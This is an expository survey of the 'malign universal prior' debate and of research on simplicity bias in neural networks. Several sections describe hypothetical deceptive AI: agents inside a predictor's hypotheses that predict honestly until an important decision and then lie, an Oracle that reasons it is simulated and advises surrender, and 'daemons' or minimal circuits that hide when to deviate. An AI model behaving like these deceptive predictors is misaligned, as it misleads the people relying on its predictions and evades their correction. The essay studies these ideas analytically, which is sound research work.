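Xu compares the 16 bytes with the information that a user of the prior would have fed in before making an important decision. This information would show, among other things, that someone is using the Solomonoff prior, with a particular universal machine, to make that decision. He guesses that it comes to at least a megabyte, and concludes that every program that still fits the data is about a million bytes long. Specifying a universe of agents would take at most 1,000 of those bytes, leaving almost all of the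 million to specify agents who care about this particular decision. Xu admits that he may have this step of the reasoning backwards. A much shorter program can also produce a megabyte of data if the data have enough structure, so there may be far less room for extra detail than he suggests.

The agents don't need to beat the Solomonoff prior on every possible sequence, which no predictor can do. They can ignore every universe in which nobody uses the prior, and every user whose language makes the agents' universe long to describe. Xu's last guess is that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion. If only one decision in 1,000 is important enough to influence, the agents can concentrate their effort a further thousandfold. People in this debate call the gain from concentrating on such universes the anthropic update.

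A factor of a thousand is worth about 10 bits, a million 20 and a billion 30, so the agents gain 30 to 40 bits over a program that spreads its weight evenly. Forty bits is a factor of about a trillion, but it is only five bytes, and Xu's range for the agents' universe is nearly a thousand bytes wide. The gain can decide which program gets more weight only if the agents' program and the honest one are otherwise almost equally long.

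### Wei Dai's comparison of the two programs

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about universal priors, gave a reason to expect nearly equal program lengths. Dai compares two universes with the same laws of physics but different starting conditions, in a passage quoted in full in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025). In Predictoria, someone uses the Solomonoff prior to make decisions. In Adversaria, a civilization has spread through its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, in which it can intervene at crucial moments.

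Write K(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a when b is already available. The program for the real Predictoria has length

K(physics) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions | physics) + K(pointer to the planet | the rest)

and the program for one of the simulations has length

K(physics) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions | physics) + K(pointer to the simulation | the rest)

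The physics is the same in both. Adversaria's program doesn't have to describe the civilization, its computers or its plans, because these develop from the starting conditions. So the comparison comes down to the starting conditions and the pointers. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Part of the program | Real planet, in bits | One simulation, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 1,000 | 1,000 |
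| Starting conditions | 300 | 300 |
| Pointer | 400 | 410 |
| Total | 1,700 | 1,710 |

A single simulation has about 1/1,000 of the weight of the real planet, but there are a trillion simulations, or about 2^40, so together they have about 2^30 times the real planet's weight. If only one civilization in a million goes on to run such simulations, their combined weight falls by another 20 bits, which still leaves it about 1,000 times that of the real planet. A pointer chosen at random is therefore more likely to land on one of the copies than on the original.

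Each day without an intervention should count as evidence against the simulations, since an intervention was possible. Wei Dai answers that the simulators can stop a simulation soon after intervening and use the computers for a new one, which starts from a later state of the untouched original. Wyeth objects that a complete program must also specify the moment of the intervention. At most 2^n moments can have descriptions of n bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as history gets longer, and Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is going to intervene. Wyeth concedes that this could take a very long time, during which the fear of an intervention might affect important decisions.

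If the two universes can have different physics, Wyeth thinks the question is whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than a pointer to our planet. The real universe's program has to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a computer on an inhabited planet, and not from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. Adversaria's program can leave most of this out, because its inhabitants only care about influencing someone who makes decisions. Wyeth can't tell which program is shorter. He notes that the real universe's program can't be much longer, since a universe full of intelligent life also makes "intelligence" short to describe, and that concept makes the pointer to our planet short too.

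This advantage exists because a Solomonoff predictor's hypotheses are about its own stream of data. The predictor has no built-in assumption that the stream comes from a computer in the world, so the true theory has to include a rule connecting the world to the stream, which makes it longer. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, called this the heart of the problem in a review of Xu's post. She has developed a framework that doesn't need such rules, and she expects the astronomical advantage of the malign programs to disappear in it. Christiano agreed that the framework removes one of their advantages, but not that it solves the problem.

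### Whether the agents could control the output

The agents have to write their message where the program will read it. Most simple ways of reading a universe start at the beginning, long before anyone has evolved, or look at places that no civilization can reach. Xu gives Christiano's reply that the honest program has the same difficulty. To predict a typist, it has to start reading at a particular time and keyboard. A late starting time doesn't have to take many bits to specify, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The program could also wait for an unusual signal and start reading after it, which would give the agents as much time as they liked.

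Michael Cohen, who studies the safety of idealized agents, extended the objection in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants of a simulated world can study its physics, but they can't learn by observing it how the machine turns that world into output, because the output has no effect on the world. For every machine that prints a one in some situation, there is an equally probable machine that prints a zero instead. Even a small machine with 80 output instructions and three options for each allows 3^80 possible output rules, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which one the machine uses. Cohen concludes that they can't steer the output, however intelligent they are.

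Christiano replied in the discussion below the post that if the agents encode the whole past record followed by their false prediction, but swap zeros and ones, the output won't match the past record and that program will drop out long before the important decision. Guessing the convention takes the agents one bit, and the honest program needs the same bit. The agents also don't need to know the true output rule. They only need the rules that would read one of their signals to have more total weight than the rules that would read one particular camera on Earth. They could write in star-sized clumps of matter, control the most energetic events in their universe, and build a quadrillion cameras, all at once.

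This seems to answer the claim that control is impossible, but it leaves open how many bits the agents' plan costs. Cohen made rough estimates for each step:

| What has to be true of the program | Cohen's estimate, in bits |
|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 |
| Output has not begun before they can act | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| They decide to imitate data that matter to decision-makers | 15 |
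| They decide to deceive | 5 |
| Total | 96 |

Cohen compared this with a program that contains no agents but directly picks out the data that matter to decision-makers. Such a program would get the same gain as the agents from concentrating on important cases and would never make deliberately false predictions. He put its length at 30 bits, so on his figures it outweighs the agents by a factor of 2^66. During the discussion he lowered his 40-bit figure to 25, which still leaves the agent-free program 51 bits ahead.

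Christiano thought a fair comparison would let the agents' program take a shortcut too, by scanning possible worlds for any signal that looks as if someone built it to be found. He thought such a signal was extremely likely to be simpler to specify than "a prediction that matters to someone", while Cohen guessed that the two are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Neither derived his estimate, and Cohen's own range for the third step ran from 18 to 150 bits. The choice of programming language could easily shift the result by more than the amount in dispute.

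### Cost, competition and correction by data

The prior doesn't penalize programs for long running times, but the simulators need real computing resources, which they might prefer to use for things they value directly. Xu replies that the resources needed are roughly fixed, while the number of universes they could influence is large, and that some universes will have far more computing power than others. Christiano adds that a civilization can use fewer resources on average by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which reduces the agents' weight by about 7 bits, or a factor of 100. If they started with 1,000 times the weight of the honest program, they would still have ten times its weight and control about 91% of the prediction.

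There may be many such civilizations with opposed aims. If they foresee that their efforts will cancel, they may not try. Xu doubts that this would deter them, because a program's weight falls so fast with its length that one simple universe might dominate any given version of the prior, and because different civilizations would care about different decisions. A hundred equally strong rivals could also each agree to act with a probability of 1%, or bargain over what to do, though civilizations that can't communicate would find it hard to reach such agreements. But cancellation wouldn't restore an accurate prediction unless the agents gave up. If, for strategic reasons, half the weight predicts yes and half predicts no, the user gets a probability of 50%, whatever the truth is.

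The user could also make manipulation harder by choosing the universal machine at random, based on precise details of history that would take a lot of computation to simulate. The agents then couldn't identify users whose language favours them, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain from doing so. Xu points out that some universes may have enough computing power to run the simulation.

A more basic objection comes from the regret bound, which limits how much worse the mixture can do than any program in it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in another review of Xu's post that agents lose weight whenever they mispredict, so with enough data they can't keep any influence in a computable world. The bound doesn't cover worlds that contain a Solomonoff predictor or react to its outputs, and Wentworth thinks malign agents matter only in those worlds. Christiano replied that the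 agents could predict honestly except on important decisions where the user gets feedback too late or never. The bound allows this, because it limits the total error but not where the error falls. Wentworth accepted the point about feedback, but thought the key question was whether the user can tell which decision is right and train on such cases beforehand.

Christiano added that the problem is "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases". It arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses, and he thinks there are other good reasons to avoid that situation.

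### Can the agents know whom they are influencing?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different doubt in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The agents live inside programs and the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so they can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it. This means they can't work out how to use their influence over it. They could simulate someone who uses a computable substitute, but people who want answers in a reasonable time would choose one that favours fast programs. A program that has to simulate a whole universe before it prints anything would have too little weight in that substitute for the agents to influence it.

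Even a substitute may be too slow for the agents to simulate. If it resembles the Solomonoff prior, it runs many programs, including the one that contains the agents. They would then be simulating a universe that simulates them, along with many irrelevant galaxies, and each level of nesting runs more slowly than the one above. By the time the inner simulation reached the prediction they wanted to change, the corresponding moment in their own world would be long past.

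One commenter answered that people often influence a process without being able to reproduce it. An expert on a panel of ten can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, and exploit them without simulating the government. nostalgebraist agrees that the argument needs a gap between what it takes to use the prior and what it takes to understand it well enough to steer it, but says nobody has shown that this gap exists. The expert example gives only limited support, because a real expert can watch how the government reacts, while the agents in Christiano's description never learn whether any of their efforts worked. The agents also have to reproduce a long record of data exactly before their lie can have any effect.

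Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument does not need the Solomonoff prior. In his story, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. When aliens demand territory, the humans ask, for both fighting and giving in, whether their President will approve of the outcome in ten years. By any normal calculation, they should fight. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so simulations probably far outnumber real cases. It also reasons that the simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values than the humans', and that they can show a simulated Oracle an approving President only if it advised giving in. It concludes that it is probably in such a simulation and predicts that giving in will lead to approval.

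Nothing in the story requires a sum over programs. Matolcsi traces the error partly to the Oracle's point of view. A simulation that uses little compute may contain only the Oracle, so a farmer whose land goes to the aliens has much less reason to think he is simulated. Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was asking for a probability when the humans cared about expected value, which also depends on how much a decision matters.

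Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the Oracle assigns a 99.9% probability to being in a simulation. In a simulation, the President approves only of giving in. In reality, the chance of approval is 90% after fighting and 20% after giving in. The overall probability of approval is then about 0.1% for fighting and 99.9% for giving in. Now suppose the real decision matters a million times as much as a simulated one, because it determines what happens to real planets. Weighted by importance, the figures are about 90% for fighting and 20% for giving in, almost the same as if there were no simulations.

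If Matolcsi is right, replacing the Solomonoff prior with another would not remove the danger, since any predictor that can reason well enough about who might be simulating it could reach the Oracle's conclusion. Kosoy's review makes a similar claim about any powerful system that prefers simple hypotheses about its own observations. But Matolcsi also doubts that the problem will matter in practice soon, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

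Others who accept much of the argument also play down its importance. Charlie Steiner did so in a 2022 post titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.", which is listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of the debate. Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought that if an ideal reasoner takes simulators seriously, we should too, and then nobody is under attack. He changed his mind when he realized that the prior assigns a low probability to its own running on a computer, which we know is a mistake. He compares the resulting inference to that of someone so struck by being a thinking being and not a rock that he concludes a thinking being must have made the universe for him.

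Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because Adversaria has to meet many conditions. Its laws must be simple, and it must evolve intelligent life early enough for the pointer to stay short. Its inhabitants must have vast computing power, care strongly about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they can barely reason about. Each condition lowers the share of universes that qualify by some number of bits, but without an estimate of the total, Wyeth's guess is no better supported than Xu's opposite one.

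### Whether a running-time charge removes the problem

A penalty on running time lowers the weight of the agents' program, which has to simulate a universe until life evolves and then keep running while the inhabitants simulate other universes. Kt adds 332 bits to the length of a program that takes 10^100 steps and 40 bits to one that takes a trillion. With these running times, the agents' program still has more weight than a fast model of the typist if it is more than 292 bits shorter. The penalty also lowers the weight of a straightforward simulation of our own universe, which is slow because it too has to run until life evolves.

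A strict time limit excludes all such universes, however short their programs are. One commenter on Wyeth's post notes that it also excludes the true physics of our world, so the search can only find some efficient method of prediction that happens to work. That method might itself be a learning system with goals. A time limit rules out agents that take billions of years to evolve, but not agents that a short, fast program specifies directly.

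In *Open question* (2018), Christiano calls such an agent a daemon. It predicts well as a means to its own goals, perhaps because it has realized that only good predictors survive, and under different conditions it may make predictions that serve those goals but harm the user. He asked whether minimal circuits are free of daemons. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations, and the minimal circuit for a task is the one that performs it well enough with the fewest operations. A daemon has to use some operations to check whether now is the time to deviate, so one would expect a smaller circuit to do the same task without the check.

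Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that this reasoning doesn't rule daemons out. Sometimes the smallest circuit for a task searches for a model while it runs and then uses whatever it finds, even if that model isn't itself minimal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quick search takes 1,000 operations and finds a model that needs 500, while a more careful search takes 5,000 operations and finds a model that needs only 100. The minimal circuit uses the quick search, because the total is 1,500 operations rather than 5,100. But the model it finds uses 400 more operations than the other model, and some of these could go into deciding when to deceive.

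This result depends on a search of this kind being the most efficient way to perform some set of tasks. If it is, one can construct a task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. The tasks people care about need not be like this, and critics doubt that search is the most efficient method for the tasks and architectures in use today. The argument also doesn't show that looking for small circuits causes deception. The size penalty may not apply to the inner model, in which case one could try applying it there too.

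Training a neural network isn't a search for a minimal circuit. A standard network performs a fixed number of operations per step whatever its weights are, so leaving some operations unused doesn't in itself reduce the training loss. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, but the size of the weights is a different quantity from the number of operations.

### What carries over to a trained network

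A trained network can't simulate a universe for long enough that civilizations appear in it. Without such a simulation, there is no Adversaria to outnumber Predictoria, no pointer to compare, and nobody who could spend billions of years choosing which decisions to influence. Xu's byte counts and Wei Dai's comparison are therefore not evidence about how likely a language model is to contain an agent.

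The lesson of python^10 does carry over. If the shortest way to perform many tasks uses a general mechanism, a preference for short solutions will favour that mechanism along with whatever other properties it has. In a network, that mechanism could be a general ability to pursue goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Their questions, which don't involve other universes, are under what circumstances training produces such a model and how its objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on.

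The reply to "malign implies complex" applies here too. A network with a goal and the ability to plan would not need separate weights to determine when to misbehave, since it could work this out from the goal. But the goal and the planning ability would still have to fit into the network, and gradient descent would still have to find them.

In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks generalize in ways that people don't endorse. He considers this an alignment problem. His argument doesn't depend on simulators, because a network can generalize badly without containing an agent.

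The malign prior argument also has an advantage over any argument about trained networks, because the Solomonoff prior gives every program a positive weight. Programs with treacherous agents are therefore certainly in it, and the only dispute is about how much weight they have. Xu needs just one suitable universe that is simple enough. A trained network, however, is a single setting of weights that gradient descent happened to reach. The existence of a deceptive setting doesn't make training likely to reach it.

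## Testing whether neural networks favour simple functions

The chance that training produces a given behaviour depends partly on how many settings of the weights produce it. If most settings that fit the data make a network behave simply, even a training method that picked one of them at random would usually produce a simple network. Researchers can test this in small networks by drawing the weights at random, without training, and recording what each network does.

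Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues introduced the test in 2018. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used it to ask why trained networks do well on new data, a puzzle the statistician Leo Breiman had raised in 1995. Networks often have many more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels, so one would expect them to memorize the examples and fail on everything else. The paper's 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, has further tests in its appendices.

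### Random weights and strings of outputs

The main experiments use Boolean functions, which take a fixed number of bits and return one bit. A function of two bits has four possible inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and its four outputs in that order describe it completely. For example, 0110 describes the function that returns 1 when the two input bits differ and 0 otherwise. A function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, so it takes a string of 128 bits to describe, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions.

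The test has four steps:

1. Draw every weight at random from a bell curve.
2. Run the network on all 128 inputs and write down the string of outputs.
3. Repeat this many times (Mingard and colleagues used 100 million draws) and count how often each string comes up.
4. Compare each string's frequency with its complexity.

The frequencies estimate P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. This is a prior over functions because the weights do not yet depend on any data.

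The smallest case is easy to work out by hand. Take a single unit with two weights, w1 and w2, which returns a one if w1 × (first bit) + w2 × (second bit) is greater than zero. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the unit computes these functions:

| Weights | Function | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0000 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0111 | 1/4 |
| Only w1 positive, and larger in size than w2 | 0011 | 1/8 |
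| Only w1 positive, and smaller in size than w2 | 0010 | 1/8 |
| Only w2 positive, and larger in size than w1 | 0101 | 1/8 |
| Only w2 positive, and smaller in size than w1 | 0100 | 1/8 |

If the strings are grouped by whether they have zero, one, two or three ones, each group has a total probability of 1/4. According to the preprint, a 2019 proof shows that this pattern holds for any number of input bits. With seven input bits, a string can have from 0 to 127 ones, so the string of 128 zeros, which is the only string without ones, has a probability of 1/128. Tossing a coin for each output would produce it with a probability of 1/2^128. The unit has this bias because a great many weights produce the string of zeros.

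### The bound and how it differs from the Solomonoff prior

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the experiments need a substitute. Mingard and colleagues mostly use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. It counts the distinct substrings that a simple routine finds as it reads a string from left to right, so a string that keeps repeating itself scores low. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the frequencies fit the bound

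P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K'(f) + b)

where K'(f) is the substitute complexity of f. The numbers a and b depend on the network and on the complexity measure, but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have. The 2018 networks used ReLU units, a standard type that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, and the bias hardly changed when the researchers drew the weights from a different distribution.

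The formula resembles the coding theorem, but that theorem also guarantees a high probability to every string with a short program. The bound for networks is only an upper limit, and some simple functions have probabilities far below it. In one test with five input bits, none of 100 million random networks produced the string 1001 repeated eight times. The preprint argues that such exceptions have little total probability, because only unusually simple weight settings produce them, and most settings are complex.

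The slope in the coding theorem is provably 1, but researchers choose a and b to fit the frequencies they measure. Lempel-Ziv complexity is also a crude substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but their Lempel-Ziv score would be almost as high as a random string's because the measure relies on finding repeated substrings. The score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. Other measures give similar results on Boolean functions, including the number of logical operations needed to write the function down and how often changing one input bit changes the output. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues used the second of these on transformers in 2022. As of the preprint, Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison for popular image datasets.

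A bias towards strings of nearly all zeros or nearly all ones can also pass for a bias towards simplicity, since such strings compress well. Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, separated the two with strings such as 0101 repeated, which is very simple but has equal numbers of zeros and ones. The networks in that study were quantum circuits with adjustable settings. The results depended on how the circuit took in its data:

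- With one method, circuits able to compute every function showed no bias at all.
- Two other methods produced only a bias towards lopsided strings.
- A fourth did favour simple strings, but its circuits couldn't compute parity (whether the number of ones in the input is odd), even for three bits.

A model that can be adjusted to fit many functions therefore doesn't automatically favour simple ones. Ordinary networks show a stronger preference for simplicity. Among strings with equal numbers of zeros and ones, they produce 0101 repeated much more often than the average string.

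### Weakening the bias

To show that the simplicity bias, rather than some other property networks share, makes them do well on new data, researchers have to vary the bias and measure the effect. ReLU networks are unsuitable for this because their bias barely changes with the choice of random weights. Mingard and colleagues instead used networks with ten layers of 40 units that use tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off for large inputs. In these networks, the standard deviation of the random weights, σ_w, controls the strength of the bias. At σ_w = 1, the bias is about as strong as in ReLU networks.

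Larger values of σ_w push the network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs get unrelated outputs, and the string of outputs looks more and more random. The preprint includes a proof that the bias disappears in the limit of infinitely wide and deep networks with infinitely spread-out weights, where every output is an independent coin toss. In the ten-layer networks, the bias only weakened. Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average probability.

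That is still too weak, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about 2^100 times as many functions of complexity 120 as of complexity 20. If a is 1, each complex function has 2^(-100) times the probability of a simple one, so a random network is equally likely to have either complexity. If a is 0.8, each complex function has 2^(-80) times the probability, so a random network is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20.

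The measurements follow this pattern. At σ_w = 1 all levels of complexity came up about equally often, while at σ_w = 8 nearly all the networks computed complex functions. Merely counting functions would suggest that every network computes something complicated, which is wrong at σ_w = 1. (Arguments that count the goals a model could have also need to say how probable each one is.)

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs of a target function until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one uniformly at random did no better than chance on the test half. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made significantly more errors than those with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. The networks with σ_w = 1 most often learned a function simpler than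 the target, while those with σ_w = 8 typically learned a more complex one.

In a further experiment with 100 training inputs, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. As the limit rose, the error of the uniform learner grew steadily, but that of the networks with σ_w = 1 hardly changed, since they rarely produced complex functions even without the limit. In 10,000 samples, the networks with σ_w = 1 produced no function with a complexity above about 70, and those with σ_w = 8 produced none below that level.

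A bias towards simplicity does not help with every target. "No free lunch" theorems show that all learners have the same average error, 50% here, over all 2^128 targets. A network that beats chance on simple targets must therefore do slightly worse than chance on others, and on parity it sometimes does. The bias helps if the targets that people care about are simple, and there is some independent evidence that they are for images. One study found that the handwritten digits in MNIST, which have 784 pixels each, vary in only about 15 independent ways, and that the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 pixel values each, vary in about 35.

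### Separating the network's part from the data's

The Boolean experiments are small enough to calculate how much of the outcome comes from the network and how much from the data. Suppose that a function gives the wrong output on a fraction ε of all inputs. The chance that it agrees with m random training examples is about (1 − ε)^m. With an error of 10% and 64 examples, this is about 0.1%. This likelihood depends on the data but not on the network, whereas the prior over levels of complexity, P(K), comes from random weights and doesn't depend on the data. Bayes' rule then gives

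share of trained networks with complexity K ∝ P(K) × the average of (1 − ε)^m

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The average covers only the five functions of each complexity with the fewest errors, since functions with more errors rarely survive. (Using one or fifty instead made little difference.)

Mingard and colleagues compared this prediction with 1,000 trained networks for each of several targets and training set sizes, at both values of σ_w. The prediction captured the main trends. With few training examples, many functions fit the data, so the prediction depends largely on the prior. More examples shift it towards the target's complexity.

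They couldn't do this calculation for images because the networks and datasets are too large, but they found the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Raising σ_w or adding layers made the trained networks worse on new images. When they replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had on complex Boolean targets.

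### Random weights and gradient descent

Developers don't draw random weights until a set happens to fit the data. They draw them once and then use gradient descent, so the bias of random weights matters only if gradient descent ends up in roughly the same places. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in a 2021 paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form, which uses a small batch of examples at each step.) For each function, they compared two probabilities:

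- the probability that gradient descent ends with that function
- the probability that random weights compute it, given that they fit the training data

The two probabilities were close for several types of network, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. The researchers calculated the second probability with approximations that are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The preprint adds a direct comparison for the seven-bit functions, which also shows close agreement.

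Other evidence suggests that gradient descent isn't the main source of the bias. Some related methods predict directly from the prior of an infinitely wide network, without gradient descent, and do almost as well on standard datasets as networks trained with it. Gradient descent also didn't make the networks with σ_w = 8 generalise well, though it could have moved their weights towards simple functions.

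The agreement is only approximate, and gradient descent has biases of its own. In one study, networks trained with small batches did up to 5% better on new data than those trained with large ones, though later work suggests this may be because training with small batches takes more steps. Networks also tend to learn the simpler aspects of their data first, so the outcome can depend on when training stops. Networks of ordinary width also change their internal features as they train, which the infinitely wide approximations leave out. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases of this kind, beyond the simplicity bias of random weights. This makes it risky to extend results on seven-bit functions to models trained on text.

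These results fit the first of Hubinger's two views of training better than the second, since the route training takes seems to matter less than how many weight settings produce each function. They don't show that training always finds the simplest fit, because different starting weights led to many different functions even with the same target and training examples.

### How the preferred function changes with the amount of data

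In the Boolean experiments the labels had no noise and training continued until the network made no mistakes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, study the more usual case in which several imperfect rules compete. They propose that a trained network behaves like the best two-part code. For N training examples, it uses the rule with the smallest

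length of the rule in bits + N × extra log loss per example

where "extra" means compared with the best possible predictions. As with the surface statistics and the authors with goals, the winning rule can change as data are added.

One of their illustrations is a network that sorts photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. It could rely on the background, since water birds usually appear in front of water. It could rely on the bird's body. Or it could also learn to recognize where each photograph came from, and use the fact that some sources contain more water birds than others. With invented figures, the totals might look like this:

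| Rule | Length, in bits | Extra loss per photograph | Total for 1,000 | Total for 10,000 | Total for 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 3,100 | 60,100 |
| Body | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 21,000 |
| Body and source | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,010 | 10,100 | 12,000 |

The background rule wins up to 4,500 photographs, the body rule from there to 100,000, and the body-and-source rule after that. Only the body rule is reliable on photographs from a new source. The preference for simple rules is therefore harmful below 4,500 photographs, because it favours the background rule. Between 4,500 and 100,000, it helps by keeping the network from relying on the source.

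Marty and colleagues tested the idea on networks that classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. They coloured the digits to give a simple but unreliable clue, and added a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a set of patterns that differed between sources. A larger set takes more bits to learn, so they could control the length of the watermark rule by changing the size of the set. They report that as the data grew, networks moved through the same sequence of rules as the best two-part code.

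Prequential coding estimates the length of a rule by adding up a learner's losses while it is still learning the rule. The length therefore depends on the learner and what is already built into it. This is the right kind of measure for a claim about networks, but using it makes the theory less independent of the behaviour it predicts. If a network needs few examples to learn about colour, colour counts as simple, so it is not very surprising that networks trained on few examples use colour. Predicting where a network will switch from one rule to another is a harder test of the theory.

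If the account also holds for large models, step 3 of the argument from simplicity needs a qualification. Training would favour simple fits most strongly when data are scarce. With plenty of data, simplicity would matter mainly for choosing between rules that predict about equally well.

### Where a preference for simplicity does harm

Rules like the one about backgrounds are called shortcuts. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that one should distrust simple solutions to problems that took evolution millions of years and have puzzled engineers for decades. It proposes training a small network first. If that network does well on a problem that should be hard, the data probably contain a shortcut, and developers can use this as a warning when they train the full-sized network. Ordinary test data may not reveal the shortcut, because they often contain it too.

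The harm can also come from a design choice that works well on standard tests. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, studied models that forecast measurements over time. Many of these read the data in blocks, and large blocks made the models favour slow trends over rapid changes. This preference for smooth patterns is related to a preference for strings with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but not the same. Developers redesigned one such model, Chronos, partly by using larger blocks, and checked the new version on well-known benchmarks. But the original was more accurate on chaotic systems, where rapid changes carry essential information.

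Mingard and colleagues accept that too much simplicity bias can make a network miss subtle features of its data. They treat this as a question about improving networks that already work, and say their results address only why such networks work at all.

### Does the bias explain why networks generalize?

Sterkenburg discusses these experiments as a recent attempt to explain deep learning with Solomonoff induction. He finds the measured bias interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity, because every predictor favours simplicity by some measure and these networks happen to match one popular compression method. Identifying that bias, he writes, "can only be a starting point", and researchers still have to say for which kinds of data it is appropriate. In a footnote, he wonders whether the references to Solomonoff are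 just "decorative prose", a phrase from a paper co-written by Ard Louis, one of the experimenters.

The experimenters have a good answer to part of this objection. They used an existing measure of simplicity rather than inventing one to suit the networks, and several other measures gave similar results. They also found two things that an arbitrary relabelling of "simple" would not have produced: errors on simple targets rose when they weakened the bias, and a calculation from the prior and the data predicted the main trends in what training would find.

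The two sides mostly agree on the need to study the data. The preprint says that any justification of Occam's razor must rest on some prior knowledge of the target, citing Sterkenburg's earlier work. It also leaves open whether the links to Solomonoff induction are "superficial or profound". Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick have proposed that real data suit simple functions because the laws of physics tend to produce such functions. That would explain some of neural networks' success with images and scientific data, but it's less clear what it implies for text.

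Sterkenburg's objection is stronger against step 3 than against the experiments. That step needs a measure by which models of people are simple for the network, and evidence that training favours models that are simple by that measure. Lempel-Ziv complexity can't be that measure, because it scores only a network's outputs, not how the network computes them. Two networks with the same outputs get the same score, even if one of them produces them by pursuing a goal.

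## Testing whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

A language model's training loss is linked to program length more directly than the Lempel-Ziv score of a small network's outputs is. Arithmetic coding can turn any next-token predictor into a lossless compressor. The sender and the receiver both run the model, and the message is at most about two bits longer than the model's total log loss on the text. Training a model to reduce log loss therefore also makes it a better compressor. Solomonoff induction gives high probability to data that short programs can print, and some researchers conclude that language models approximate it. If they did, the regret bound and the convergence theorem might carry over to them, and step 3 of the argument from simplicity would have much firmer support.

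### Three claims about compression

The conclusion runs together three different claims:

1. The model compresses its data.
2. The model itself has a short description.
3. The model's predictions average over all programs, weighted by length.

A model can compress text well without being a short program. Suppose a training text has 10 trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, so it takes 16 bits per token to store, or 160 trillion bits. A model with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each reduces this to 3 bits per token. The compressed text then takes 30 trillion bits and the model another 0.16 trillion. This is excellent compression, but 160 billion bits is an enormous program. One could instead send the short training program and let the receiver train the network as the text arrives. The code then contains no weights, but it uses more bits for the early text, which the network predicts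 poorly.

Only the claim about averaging over all programs describes Solomonoff induction. A model could compress well and have a short description without doing this averaging. In the example with 0101010101, a predictor that had only the rule "alternate for ever" would compress the ten bits slightly better than the mixture. But if the eleventh bit is a one, the mixture can shift its weight to the coin and "alternate, then ones", while the single-rule predictor has no other program to use.

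### Training networks on the output of random programs

A network can learn to average over hypotheses without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose developers train one on draws from many barrels. Half of the barrels have an unknown mix of colours, a third have ten balls of each colour, and a sixth produce alternating colours. After a green ball and then a white one, the network would minimise its expected log loss by giving green a probability of 2/3, the same answer that Bayes' rule gave. The frequency of each kind of barrel in the training data acts as the network's prior.

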